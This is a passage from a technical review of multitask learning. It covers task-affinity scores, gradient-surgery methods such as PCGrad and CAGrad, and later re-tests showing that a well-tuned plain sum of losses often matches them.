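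Zhang and Cheng then reduced the overlap between the tasks, defined as the number of molecules with both labels divided by the number with at least one. The agreement between the two measures was 0.79 at full overlap, 0.70 at 50 per cent, 0.53 at 40 per cent, 0.25 at 30 per cent and 0.15 at 10 per cent. They put the threshold at about 30 per cent and recommend an overlap of at least 40 per cent. They measured overlaps below 5 per cent in MoleculeNet, a widely used collection of molecular datasets, and claim that low overlap explains seven years of inconsistent results in multitask learning.

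The experiment supports a narrower claim because its ground truth comes from the shared molecules, so it too becomes less reliable as the overlap shrinks. Zhang and Cheng attribute about half of the decline to this problem. There is also some doubt about which data they used. They say the experiment used SIDER, a dataset of drug side effects with 351 task pairs, but they list results for only 66 pairs.

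Tasks can also have correlated answers without benefiting from joint training. Zhang and Cheng measured the benefit separately on 66 pairs of toxicity tasks and found a correlation of 0.71 with the gradient cosine. This is better evidence that gradients can predict which tasks to combine. But those tasks had full overlap, so the test can't show where the cosine stops predicting the benefit.

Their theoretical argument is that gradients from separate inputs are statistically independent, given the network's weights, and so carry no information about how the tasks are related. This doesn't follow when both sets of inputs are random samples from the same source. Each gradient is then a noisy estimate of its task's average gradient, and the two averages can still agree or conflict. For example, when Fifty and colleagues took each trial step on training photographs in their 2021 experiments but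 measured its effect on separate validation photographs, the affinities had a correlation of 0.98 with the usual ones and led to equally good groups.

But those photographs all came from the same collection. Zhang and Cheng's warning is more plausible when the inputs come from different sources, because the gradients may then differ for reasons unrelated to the tasks. They say the threshold needs separate testing outside chemistry, and that language tasks may share no inputs. The tasks in Taskonomy and CelebA share every image, so low overlap can't explain poor predictions on those datasets.

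### How well affinity predicts the final result

Predictions on those two datasets have been poor in later tests. In *It's a Match!*, Azorin, Gallo and colleagues (2023) compared six affinity scores on the usual five Taskonomy tasks. They trained every pair and measured each task's gain over a half-size single-task network. The correlation between the lookahead score and the 20 measured gains was −0.02. The score did not identify the best partner for any of the five tasks, though random choice would also miss all five about a quarter of the time.

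The failure was clearest for keypoints. The score for edges as a partner was about 20 times the score for normals, but training with edges improved keypoints by only 1.26 per cent, while training with normals improved them by 29.56 per cent. Affinity had also failed to identify normals as a useful partner for keypoints in 2021. Azorin and colleagues kept the same settings, so badly trained baselines may account for part of these large gains, as in 2020. They also computed the score in networks with two tasks instead of all five, so they did not repeat the original method exactly.

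The best of the six scores measured how much a single-task network improved when given the correct answer to another task as an extra input. It correlated with the real gains at 0.47 and identified the best partner for four of the five tasks. But for five tasks it needs more computation than training all the pairs, so it doesn't work as a shortcut.

*Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning* (Ayman, Mukhopadhyay and Laszka, 2026) skips the trial steps and computes the approximate effect from the inner product of the gradients, with an added term for momentum, the part of each update that carries over from earlier steps. The paper compares its score and the 2021 score with the real gains for pairs of tasks on four datasets.

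| Dataset | 2021 lookahead score | 2026 score |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Temperature time series | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Molecules | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Public transport demand | 0.10 | 0.36 |

The approximation surprisingly does better than the quantity it approximates, possibly because of its momentum term. This term is the same for every partner of a given task, so it can help predict which tasks benefit from joint training in general, but not which partner is best.

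Ayman and colleagues improve the prediction further by training a few groups. They fit a curve that converts the scores into gains, then add a correction that depends on which tasks are in the group. With ten training groups, the correlation between predicted and actual gains in new groups rose to 0.45 on CelebA and 0.84 on the temperature data. The final networks improved much less. On CelebA, the total error with three networks was 49.61, against 50.22 for groups chosen by the 2021 method and 48.63 for the best possible groups. With two networks, the 2021 method did slightly better, at 49.67 against 49.92.

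Other methods estimate results for whole groups of tasks. *Scalable Multi-Objective and Meta Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025) describes one for reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards. The method uses gradients to estimate performance on random sets of tasks, converts the estimates into an affinity for each pair of tasks, and uses the affinities to cluster the tasks.

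### The same groups with different training

Gao and colleagues do not use a separate affinity score. Their network starts with one backbone for each group, and every backbone has a head for every task. Training adjusts the weights and, at the same time, the probability that each task belongs to each group. The probabilities gradually settle until each task keeps only one head. This is called differentiable grouping because the program can adjust both the assignment and the weights by following a gradient.

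On Taskonomy with three groups, this method had a total loss of 0.173, compared with 0.210 for groups chosen by the 2021 affinity method, 0.199 for single-task networks and 0.223 for one joint network. In these runs the affinity groups did worse than separate training, whereas in the original experiment they had done slightly better. The exact figures may be unreliable, because one reported depth loss is about one ten-millionth, which is implausibly small for predicting distances in a photograph.

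Gao and colleagues then kept the groups their method had found and changed only how the networks trained. Training from scratch raised the total loss from 0.173 to 0.183, and starting from the weights of a joint network raised it to 0.194. They suggest that the original networks benefited from training on more tasks early on than they had to perform at the end. A score for each pair of tasks cannot capture this effect, because the final groups were the same in all three cases.

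Affinity therefore depends on the network and how it is trained as well as on the tasks, so researchers can't measure it once for two tasks and use that value everywhere. The score also doesn't show what kind of features a layer holds. If two tasks use entirely separate features, a step for one leaves the other's loss unchanged and the affinity is zero. But it can also be zero when the tasks share many features, if the step improves some of them for the second task and makes others worse.

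## Gradient surgery: removing the conflicting part of an update

Gradient surgery keeps every task in one network and changes the update that the backbone receives, whereas grouping methods deal with interference by moving tasks into separate networks. Yu and colleagues introduced the name in 2020 along with an algorithm, PCGrad ("projecting conflicting gradients"). If surgery works, at least some of the harm comes from the way the network trains, and the tasks may not need incompatible features.

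### When conflict does damage

Yu and colleagues blame a combination they call the "tragic triad": conflicting gradients, very unequal gradient sizes, and a joint loss that curves sharply upwards along the step.

The gradients' relative size matters because the larger one dominates the sum. With equal task weights, a joint step lowers the first task's loss by α(‖g₁‖² + g₁·g₂) to first order, ignoring curvature. When the gradients conflict, the step raises that loss only if g₂ is more than 1/|cos φ| times as long as g₁, where φ is the angle between them. At a cosine of −0.5, g₂ must be more than twice as long. If the two gradients have equal length, the step can't raise either task's loss to first order, whatever the angle.

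Curvature matters because it makes the slopes misleading. Suppose an update moves the backbone's weights a distance of 0.2 in a direction where the dominant task's loss has a slope of −10 and the other task's loss has a slope of 1. Based on the slopes alone, the dominant task's loss would fall by 2 and the other's would rise by 0.2. If both losses have a curvature of 100, the curvature adds ½ × 100 × 0.2² = 2 to each. The dominant task's loss then stays the same, and the other task's loss rises by 2.2.

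A shorter step would reduce this error, but short steps make slow progress along a narrow valley. Yu and colleagues built a problem with two weights in which each task's loss forms a deep, curved valley. They ran 500,000 updates with Adam, a common optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. Adam alone stalled at a point where all three conditions held, while Adam with PCGrad got past it.

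### How the projection works

PCGrad first computes each task's gradient on the backbone and checks the cosine. If the cosine is zero or positive, it leaves both gradients alone. If it is negative, PCGrad removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂

g₂′ = g₂ − (g₁·g₂ / ‖g₁‖²) g₁

Both formulas use the original gradients. g₁′ is at right angles to g₂, so a small step along it leaves the second task's loss unchanged to first order. The same holds for g₂′ and the first task. The backbone's update is the sum of g₁′ and g₂′.

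Take g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 2). Their inner product is −1, their lengths are 1 and √5, and their cosine is about −0.45. The plain sum is (0, 2). Its inner product with g₁ is 0, so the joint step gives task 1 no first-order progress, while task 2's loss falls by 4α. The projections are

g₁′ = (1, 0) + (1/5)(−1, 2) = (0.8, 0.4)

g₂′ = (−1, 2) + (1, 0) = (0, 2)

The PCGrad update is therefore (0.8, 2.4). It lowers task 1's loss by 0.8α and task 2's by 4α.

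Task 1 gains without task 2 losing anything only because the PCGrad update is longer than the plain one, at 2.53 instead of 2. A plain update of length 2.53 would lower the summed loss by 5.06α, compared with 4.8α for PCGrad. To first order, the plain gradient direction lowers the sum the most for a given length, so PCGrad gives up some total progress to share it more evenly between the tasks.

The same update can be written as a weighted sum of the original gradients, 2g₁ + 1.2g₂. The appendix to the 2020 paper derives this form for any conflicting pair, and the smaller gradient always gets the larger weight. PCGrad therefore acts like reweighting the tasks at every step.

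With three or more tasks, PCGrad compares a copy of each task's gradient with the other tasks' original gradients in random order, projecting the copy whenever the two conflict. *Task Weighting through Gradient Projection for Multitask Learning* (Bohn, Freeman and colleagues, 2024) describes the full procedure and a variant that leaves one randomly chosen task's gradient untouched, so that users can favour a task by choosing it more often. Every projection adds a positive multiple of another task's gradient, so the result is still a weighted sum of the task gradients with positive weights. But removing a conflict with one task can bring back a conflict with another, so the guarantee that no task gets worse to first order holds only for two tasks.

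### What the theorems guarantee

The paper's first theorem covers two tasks with convex (bowl-shaped) losses. Let M be an upper bound on how fast the joint gradient can change. If the step size is at most 1/M, PCGrad converges either to the minimum of the joint loss or to a point where the cosine between the two task gradients is exactly −1.

PCGrad can stop where two task gradients point in opposite directions, even when the joint loss could still fall. If g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−3, 0), PCGrad removes all of both gradients, and the backbone does not move. A plain gradient step with learning rate α would use the sum, (−2, 0), which raises task 1's loss by 2α and lowers task 2's by 6α. The weighted sum 3L₁ + L₂ has zero gradient at this point, as it would at a minimum, so PCGrad can settle on a trade-off between the tasks that corresponds to weights no one chose.

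Yu and colleagues reply that gradients from small random batches are unlikely to oppose each other exactly, and that they did not see the slow progress that a cosine near −1 could cause. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports a later test on a similar problem with two weights. PCGrad stopped as soon as it reached the Pareto set, at a point that depended on where it started.

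The second theorem does not need convex losses. It compares one PCGrad step with one plain step from the same point, and guarantees that the joint loss after the PCGrad step is no higher if three conditions hold:

- The cosine is at most −Φ, where Φ = 2‖g₁‖‖g₂‖ / (‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖²). Φ is 1 for gradients of equal length and approaches 0 as their lengths diverge, so the conflict must be strong or the lengths very unequal.
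- The curvature along the plain step is at least ℓ, and ℓ ≥ ξM, where ξ = (1 − cos² φ)‖g₁ − g₂‖² / ‖g₁ + g₂‖².
- The step size is at least 2/(ℓ − ξM).

The quantity ξ is the squared length of the PCGrad update divided by that of the plain update. Since ℓ cannot exceed M, the curvature condition requires the PCGrad update to be no longer than the plain one. The worked pair fails this condition because ξ = 1.6, and it fails the cosine condition because its cosine, −0.45, is above −0.75.

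Gradients such as (1, 0) and (−10, 2) can meet the conditions. To first order, the plain step raises task 1's loss by 9α and lowers task 2's by 94α, while PCGrad lowers them by about 0.04α and 4α. PCGrad can reach a lower joint loss than the plain step only if curvature cancels most of the plain step's gain, which the step-size condition ensures. At such a large step size, the inequality used in the proof implies that the plain step does not lower the joint loss.

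The theorem shows only that PCGrad does no worse than a plain step that is too large to work, which leaves open whether it beats a plain sum with a well-chosen step size. The two theorems also can't both apply at the same step size, because one requires at most 1/M and the other at least 2/M.

### The original experiments

In one supervised experiment, Yu and colleagues used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They treated its 20 broader categories as separate tasks, each with 2,500 training images and 500 test images. A single network trained with PCGrad classified 71 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with 67.7 per cent for a separate network per task. A routing network, which learns which layers each task should use, scored 74.7 per cent without PCGrad and 77.5 per cent with it.

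The routing comparison is more informative, because separate networks differ from the PCGrad network in their number of weights as well as in their training. The paper also lists two joint networks with shared convolutional layers and no surgery, which score 42 and 49 per cent. These entries cite earlier work, so the gap of more than 20 points between them and the PCGrad network may be partly due to differences other than surgery in the networks or their training.

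For scene understanding, the team used NYUv2, a set of indoor images with labels for segmentation, depth and surface normals. They added PCGrad to MTAN, a shared network in which each task has small attention modules that select the features it uses. The versions with and without PCGrad both set the task weights automatically from an estimate of each task's uncertainty.

| Measure | Three single-task networks | MTAN | MTAN with PCGrad |
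|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation overlap (higher is better) | 15.10 | 17.67 | 20.17 |
| Depth error (lower is better) | 0.7508 | 0.5927 | 0.5904 |
| Mean error of normals, in degrees (lower is better) | 31.76 | 31.25 | 30.01 |

Even without surgery, MTAN beat the three single-task networks on all three measures, although together they had about 1.7 times as many weights. PCGrad therefore had little or no negative transfer to remove, but it improved joint training that was already working. The PCGrad paper takes the figures for the other methods from an earlier paper and gives no error bars for this comparison.

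On street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, PCGrad improved three of four measures but raised the absolute depth error from 0.0144 to 0.0171, which is higher than a single-task network's 0.0158. On 40 face attributes from CelebA, its average error was 8.69 per cent, compared with 8.95 per cent for Sener and Koltun's method.

The training curves on NYUv2 don't fit well with the original hypothesis that surgery helps the network through difficult parts of the loss surface. Training losses should then fall faster with PCGrad, but they fell at about the same rate with and without it. Validation loss ended lower with PCGrad on two of the three tasks. Yu and colleagues conclude that PCGrad works as regularisation in supervised learning, improving results on new data without speeding up optimisation. They suggest that it makes the tasks share more of their features, but they did not examine the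 features.

Reinforcement learning experiments gave stronger evidence of an optimisation problem. They used Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. With PCGrad, one network learned every task in a set of 10 and about 70 per cent of those in a set of 50. Without PCGrad, the same network learned fewer than half the tasks in each set. Separate networks for each task eventually matched PCGrad but needed about 2 million more samples for the 10 tasks and 15 million more for the 50.

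When Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten runs per method, PCGrad's benefit was still large but smaller than first reported. On the 10 tasks, the average success rate was 49 per cent with plain joint training, 72 per cent with PCGrad and 90 per cent with a separate network for each task. On the 50 tasks, the rates were 36, 50 and 74 per cent.

Yu and colleagues looked for the three conditions directly by training a network on two of the robot tasks and measuring its gradients over the first 100 iterations. The joint loss had high curvature throughout. Most conflicts met the cosine condition until PCGrad began to solve the harder task, when the share that met it fell. This fits the hypothesis, but the share could also have fallen because the network had started to receive rewards for that task. They did not report checking the step-size condition.

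PCGrad is also slower, because it needs a separate gradient for each task. The supervised networks took up to 12 hours to train with it and 8 hours without it.

### Other ways to combine the gradients

The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) searches for an update direction that improves every task. Sener and Koltun adapted it to deep networks in 2018, two years before PCGrad. MGDA finds the shortest weighted average of the task gradients. If that vector is zero, the network is at a Pareto-stationary point and MGDA stops. Otherwise, a small gradient descent step with that vector improves all the tasks. For the worked pair, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, which gives (0.5, 0.5) and lowers both losses by 0.5α.

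MGDA normally needs one backward pass through the backbone for each task. Sener and Koltun reduce this to a single pass by choosing the task weights from the gradients with respect to the backbone's output features.

MGDA updates the network using the shortest weighted average of the task gradients, which tends to favour tasks with small gradients, even unimportant ones. Liu and colleagues trained an image classifier on 500 labelled images, with two extra tasks on unlabelled images to help it. Its accuracy was 67.05 per cent with fixed task weights and 49.27 per cent with MGDA, which they say gave too little weight to the main task.

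*GradNorm* (Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues, 2017) changes the task weights during training so that the weighted gradients have similar lengths, but it doesn't change the direction of each task's gradient. It also gives a larger gradient to a task that is falling behind, to help the tasks learn at a similar pace (*Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks*, 2020). Chen and colleagues report that GradNorm matched or beat an exhaustive search over fixed weights.

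If two gradients have equal lengths, their sum can't hurt either task to first order, so GradNorm can prevent this kind of harm without projection. In the worked example, weights of about 1.38 and 0.62 would make the lengths equal and give an update of (0.76, 1.24). Yu and colleagues found that GradNorm did worse than PCGrad on the robot tasks, and took this as evidence that surgery must change directions as well as sizes. But changing the relative sizes of two gradients also changes the direction of their sum. The result shows that PCGrad produced better updates on those tasks, but not whether other task weights could have done as well.

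CAGrad, the method of Liu and colleagues, tries to help the worst-off task while staying close to the average gradient g₀. It chooses the update d that solves

maximise minᵢ (gᵢ·d), subject to ‖d − g₀‖ ≤ c‖g₀‖

The minimum is the progress of the task that improves least, and c sets how far the update may move from the average. At c = 0, CAGrad is ordinary gradient descent, and as c grows it approaches MGDA's direction. For any c below 1, it converges to a stationary point of the average loss, so it should not stop at an arbitrary trade-off as PCGrad and MGDA can. In the worked example, CAGrad with c = 0.5 moves the update from g₀ = (0, 1) to (0.5, 1).

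Liu and colleagues compared these methods on NYUv2, using MTAN with equal task weights and averaging three runs. The last column gives the average drop across nine measures relative to three single-task networks, which together have about 1.7 times as many parameters as MTAN.

| Training method | Segmentation overlap | Depth error | Mean error of normals | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task networks | 38.30 | 0.6754 | 25.01° | – |
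| Plain sum | 39.29 | 0.5493 | 28.15° | 5.59% |
| PCGrad | 38.06 | 0.5550 | 27.41° | 3.97% |
| MGDA | 30.47 | 0.6070 | 24.88° | 1.38% |
| CAGrad | 39.79 | 0.5486 | 26.31° | 0.20% |

Here joint training did harm one task, the prediction of normals, and CAGrad reduced that harm. Averaged over the five measures for normals, the predictions were about 19 per cent worse than the baseline when training used a plain sum and about 9 per cent worse when it used CAGrad. CAGrad's overall average is near zero only because large gains in depth offset the remaining loss. MGDA's average looks good for a similar reason, since five of the nine measures concern normals and only two concern segmentation. CAGrad also had the advantage of a search over nine values of c, while the plain sum had one fixed setting.

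*Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2022) treats the choice of update as a negotiation between tasks. In its method, Nash-MTL, each task's payoff is its first-order progress, gᵢ·d, where gᵢ is the task's gradient and d is the update direction. The method uses the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule from game theory, which maximises the product of the payoffs. A payoff near zero brings the product close to zero, so the solution gives every task some progress.

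*Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) sets out the mathematics of Nash-MTL and extends it to tasks of unequal importance. The update is d = Σᵢ αᵢgᵢ, with weights that satisfy gᵢ·d = 1/αᵢ. Multiplying one task's loss by ten does not change the direction, because Nash-MTL maximizes the product of the gᵢ·d terms, and the change multiplies that product by ten for every candidate direction. With two tasks, the condition makes α₁‖g₁‖ equal to α₂‖g₂‖, so Nash-MTL takes the same direction as the sum of the gradients after they are scaled to equal length. The two methods differ more with three or more tasks.

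The next table compares the methods on the worked pair. Every update has length 1, and the figures show how much each task's loss falls per unit of step size.

| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| PCGrad | 0.32 | 1.58 | 1.90 |
| CAGrad with c = 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.34 | 1.79 |
| GradNorm with equal lengths | 0.53 | 1.18 | 1.70 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.53 | 1.18 | 1.70 |
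| MGDA | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |

All these updates are positive weighted sums of the same two gradients. The more a method helps task 1, the less total progress it makes on this step.

### Newer methods

*Gradient Deconfliction via Orthogonal Projections onto Subspaces For Multi-task Learning* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces GradOPS to address PCGrad's problem with three or more tasks. If a task's gradient conflicts with any other, GradOPS removes the part that lies in the space spanned by the other tasks' gradients. The remainder is at right angles to all of those gradients, so the order of the tasks no longer matters and no task gets worse to first order.

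The drawback of this guarantee is that when a task's gradient conflicts with one task but agrees with another, GradOPS removes the helpful part along with the harmful one. Yu and colleagues had found that agreement between gradients is worth keeping, because PCGrad did much better on the robot tasks than a method that pushes all the cosines between gradients towards zero. GradOPS does leave a gradient unchanged if it conflicts with no other task.

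Another method operates on each part of the network separately. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) applies PCGrad within each module of a transformer that learns several kinds of reasoning by reinforcement learning. The inner product of two tasks' gradients over the whole network is the sum of their inner products in each module, so the tasks can conflict in one module but agree overall. Ordinary PCGrad would then leave both gradients unchanged.

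The optimiser can also undo the effect of surgery. The guarantees assume that the network moves in the direction surgery produces, but Adam rescales each weight's update separately, which can change that direction. In the worked example, PCGrad's update is (0.8, 2.4). If Adam scaled up the first weight's update ten times as much as the second's, the direction would become (8, 2.4), and a step along it would raise task 2's loss. *Gradient-Update Mismatch* (2026) examines this problem in networks trained to satisfy physical equations, and compares the directions of several surgery methods before and after the optimiser transforms them.

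In *Towards Consistent Multi-Task Learning*, Qin, Wang and Yan also adjust the heads, training them with an extra loss that brings the tasks' gradients on the backbone closer to a common update. A task's gradient reaches the backbone through its head, so the head's weights affect how much the tasks conflict.

### What surgery leaves unchanged

These methods change the path that training takes through the possible weight settings. They add no units or connections, so the set of features the network can represent stays the same. Any harm that surgery removes was therefore avoidable without extra capacity.

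A lower training loss with gradient surgery would suggest that plain training had trouble reaching good weights. Liu and colleagues found that plain training got stuck in a small network that classified an item of clothing and a handwritten digit in the same image, while CAGrad reached a lower average training loss. Yu and colleagues' supervised gains on NYUv2 appeared mainly on new images, so gradient surgery seems to have led to weights that generalised better there.

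Even when PCGrad improves results, surgery may not have been necessary. PCGrad also changes the effective task weights and the length of the step, and better fixed weights or a better step size might give the same improvement. Its success can show that the path of training caused harm, but crediting the removal of conflict requires a comparison with a plain sum of the task losses, tuned just as carefully.

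The robot network trained with PCGrad still succeeded much less often than separate networks. This failure is hard to interpret because the network could have been too small for all the tasks, or PCGrad could have failed to find the best weights for it.

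## Re-tests of gradient surgery against a plain sum of losses

In 2022, two groups tested whether gradient surgery still helps when the ordinary sum of task losses is tuned as carefully. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues kept every task's weight at 1 in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, while Xin and colleagues varied the weights.

### One pipeline for every method

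Kurin and colleagues compared the plain sum with PCGrad, MGDA, IMTL, GradDrop and random loss weighting. IMTL's update makes the same angle with every task's gradient. GradDrop randomly drops either the positive or the negative contributions to gradient components whose sign differs between tasks. Random loss weighting draws new task weights at every step without using the gradients. The team tested it with weights from a Dirichlet distribution and with weights from a normal distribution.

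They suspected that the plain sum had looked weak in earlier work because it lacked regularisation, the standard techniques that stop a network from fitting its training examples too closely. These include dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and weight decay, which penalises large weights.

The first benchmark was Multi-MNIST, in which each image contains two overlapping handwritten digits and each task is to name one of them. Every method used dropout, and weight decay didn't help. On the 40 face attributes of CelebA, the team added dropout to the network and tried weight decay of 0, 0.0001 and 0.001 for each method. The plain sum, PCGrad and IMTL did best with 0.001, and the others with 0.0001. In each run, the team picked the training epoch with the best validation accuracy and then measured accuracy on separate test images. Several earlier papers had instead reported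 the validation results, which tend to be too favourable.

The table gives the average test accuracy (%), with 95% confidence intervals, from ten runs on Multi-MNIST and three on CelebA.

| Method | Multi-MNIST | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 94.76 ± 0.44 | 90.90 ± 0.08 |
| PCGrad | 94.79 ± 0.36 | 90.93 ± 0.11 |
| MGDA | 94.78 ± 0.20 | 90.22 ± 0.10 |
| IMTL | 94.87 ± 0.25 | 90.93 ± 0.08 |
| GradDrop | 93.47 ± 1.28 | 90.98 ± 0.03 |
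| Random weights (Dirichlet) | 94.30 ± 0.30 | 90.99 ± 0.08 |
| Random weights (normal) | 93.99 ± 0.89 | 90.95 ± 0.10 |

The CelebA intervals make it unlikely that PCGrad is more than about 0.2 points better than the plain sum, although their overlap doesn't prove that the two methods are equally good. PCGrad also took about 35 times as long per epoch. Random weights, which don't address gradient conflict, had the highest average on CelebA.

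The third supervised benchmark was Cityscapes, with segmentation and depth estimation as the tasks. The depth error was 0.0130 ± 0.0002 for the plain sum and 0.0129 ± 0.0002 for PCGrad. Segmentation overlap was 70.12 ± 0.06 per cent for the plain sum and 70.25 ± 0.07 per cent for PCGrad, a tiny advantage for PCGrad. But the team chose the best epoch separately for each measure, so one method's depth and segmentation results can come from different versions of its network. This treats the methods equally, but it can hide a trade-off between the two tasks.

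On the Meta-World robot tasks, where PCGrad's benefit had been largest, Kurin and colleagues stabilised training with standard techniques from single-task reinforcement learning. They enlarged the store of past experience, added weight decay and normalised the rewards. With these changes, no special method significantly beat the plain sum on 10 or 50 tasks, although PCGrad's average was slightly higher on 50 tasks. A run on 50 tasks took about 15 hours with the plain sum and 9 days with PCGrad.

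### Surgery as regularisation

Yu and colleagues had suspected that PCGrad acts as regularisation in supervised learning. Kurin and colleagues tested the idea on CelebA by removing dropout and weight decay. Under the plain sum, the training loss of every task then approached its minimum, and the network soon began to overfit. The specialised methods delayed overfitting, much as adding weight decay to the plain sum did. Stopping training with the plain sum at its best epoch brought its performance level with theirs.

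On this benchmark, the network had enough capacity to fit all 40 tasks at once, and gradient conflict did not prevent it from doing so, but it had difficulty generalising to new faces.

The team suggest that special methods could regularise in two ways. The first is by stopping before the summed loss reaches its minimum, as MGDA, IMTL and, with two tasks, PCGrad can do. Late in training on CelebA, MGDA and IMTL had the largest summed gradients, and their training losses were higher than the plain sum's. The second is by adding noise, as PCGrad does with more than two tasks, because its random projection order makes the effective task weights random. Noise tends to lead training to flatter minima, where small changes to the network's weights barely affect the loss, and networks at such minima may do better on new data.

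Kurin and colleagues also replaced GradDrop's rule with a random one that ignores the signs of the gradients. The results on CelebA stayed almost the same, so sign conflicts seem to have contributed little to GradDrop's performance. They offer regularisation only as a partial explanation.

### Tracing the trade-off curve

Xin and colleagues trained transformers to translate English into two languages at once. They varied the share of French examples from 10 to 90 per cent in steps of 10, which on average has the same effect as changing the weight of the French loss. They tried six learning rates for each share, so they trained 54 models per pair of languages. The models that no other model beat on both languages form a trade-off curve. The team chose a small network to increase interference, which should have favoured the special methods.

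For French with Chinese and French with German, PCGrad, MGDA, GradNorm, IMTL and random weighting all gave results on the curve. In most runs, the effective task weights of the first four barely changed during training. A method whose weights stay near 0.4 and 0.6 is in effect minimising a sum with those fixed weights, so it ends up close to that sum's point on the curve.

The best point on the trade-off curve depends on how much each task matters to the user. MGDA beat GradNorm and PCGrad when French counted for 90 per cent of the final score and Chinese for 10, but lost to both when the languages counted equally. A single average can therefore make one method look better when it only makes a different trade-off.

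For French with Romanian, the same mixture, a split of about 30 to 70, gave the best results on test sentences for both languages. The special methods settled near an even split and did clearly worse. Performance on this pair depended mainly on how strongly training regularised the small Romanian task, so Xin and colleagues doubt that special methods are effective regularisers. This doesn't rule out the effect on CelebA, but it shows that special methods can regularise the wrong task or regularise too little.

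On Cityscapes, the special methods fell inside the curve, so some weighted sum did better on both tasks. The segmentation loss was about ten times the depth loss, and most of the best models gave segmentation a weight below 0.2. This contradicts Kurin and colleagues' finding that equal weights are good enough on Cityscapes. They chose the epoch separately for each measure, which may partly explain the disagreement. The curve is also favored because it keeps the best of many runs, some of which will have been lucky.

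Calculating a separate gradient for each task slowed translation training from about 12 steps per second to 5. At about that speed, a weighted sum of the losses could train a network four times as deep. Deeper networks improved the whole trade-off curve between the two languages, while the methods that used separate gradients only selected points on the existing curve. A deeper network might also do better on each language alone, so the improvement doesn't necessarily mean that interference decreased.

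Xin and colleagues attribute the gains reported in earlier papers to poor tuning. In simulated searches over only three learning rates, the choice of those rates caused six to seven times as much variation as the random seed did, so repeating a run with new seeds misses most of the uncertainty. On CelebA, published error rates for PCGrad range from 8.69 to 10.01 per cent. The team's weighted sum had an error of 8.73 per cent on validation images and 9.23 per cent on test images. That 0.5-point gap is almost twice the advantage over MGDA that the original PCGrad paper reported.

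### Solutions that no weighted sum can reach

If every loss is convex, varying the weights in a weighted sum of the losses can reach the entire Pareto front, but neural networks' losses are not convex. In 2023, Hu and colleagues proved that a weighted sum can miss Pareto-optimal solutions even in a linear network with k tasks and q shared units, and even if training minimises the sum perfectly. This can happen only when q is smaller than k, and their proof covers q = 1 and q = k − 1.

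With one shared unit, each head can only multiply the unit's output by a number. Let the vector ŷᵢ hold task i's best possible predictions on the training examples, and let s be the unit's output, scaled to length 1. The best head then reduces the task's loss by (ŷᵢ·s)². A unit that points away from a task's best predictions is as useful as one that points towards them, because the head can multiply by a negative number.

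Suppose three tasks have vectors of length 1, and each pair of vectors has an inner product of −0.2. The largest possible reduction in any task's loss is 1. One choice of s reduces every task's loss by 0.36, and no other choice gives a better result for one task without giving a worse result for another. A second choice reduces the three losses by 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, and similar choices favour the second or third task instead.

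For any task weights that add up to 1, the balanced solution has a weighted reduction of 0.36. The weighted reductions of the three lopsided solutions average 0.4, so at least one of them is 0.4 or more. Minimising the weighted loss therefore never selects the balanced solution, although it is Pareto-optimal.

Plotting the three reductions on the axes of a graph shows the geometric reason. Each pattern of signs for the products ŷᵢ·s gives a separate curved surface, and the balanced solution lies in a valley where three of these surfaces meet. Maximising a weighted sum is like lowering a flat sheet onto the surfaces from outside, with the weights setting its tilt. The sheet rests on the higher ground around the valley whatever its tilt, so no choice of weights reaches the balanced solution.

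For q = 1, a weighted sum can reach the whole front if reversing some of the vectors ŷᵢ can leave no pair with a negative inner product. Under mild technical assumptions, it can't do so otherwise. In the example, reversing one vector changes the sign of two of the three products, so at least one always stays negative. For q = k − 1, the same test applies to the inverse of the matrix of inner products. For vectors pointing in random directions, the chance of passing the q = 1 test shrinks very quickly as tasks are added.

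Hu and colleagues tested weighted sums of losses on three tasks from SARCOS, a dataset for predicting the torques of a robot arm. They trained a one-unit linear network with each of 100,000 random sets of loss weights. The solutions tended to do well on one or two tasks and badly on the rest. MGDA and a faster version of it found balanced solutions that the weighted sums had missed.

With only two tasks, one can always reverse a vector, so this problem never arises in Hu and colleagues' linear network. Xin and colleagues traced their curves with two tasks at a time, so the linear theory gives no reason to think they missed part of the front. But Xin and colleagues used nonlinear networks, and Hu and colleagues don't know whether their proof extends to such networks.

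As one remedy, Hu and colleagues propose picking at random between several trained networks for each input. Choosing evenly among the three lopsided networks in the example would give every task an average reduction of 0.4, compared with 0.36 for the balanced solution. But storing three one-unit networks takes as much capacity as storing one network with three shared units, which could give every task the full reduction of 1. When there is room to widen the layer, widening it is better than either randomisation or surgery.

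A more practical objection to weighted sums is that sweeping the weights takes many training runs. Xin and colleagues trained 54 models for two tasks, and they admit that grid search takes a prohibitive amount of compute. For CelebA's 40 tasks, fixing the first task's weight and trying three values for each of the others would require 3³⁹ combinations, or about 4 × 10¹⁸. A method that sets the weights during a single run can therefore be useful even if some weighted sum could have reached the same result.

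### Imbalance or conflict

In *Injecting Imbalance Sensitivity for Multi-Task Learning*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that correcting imbalance between task gradients matters more than correcting conflict. They measure imbalance as the length of the longest task gradient divided by that of the shortest.

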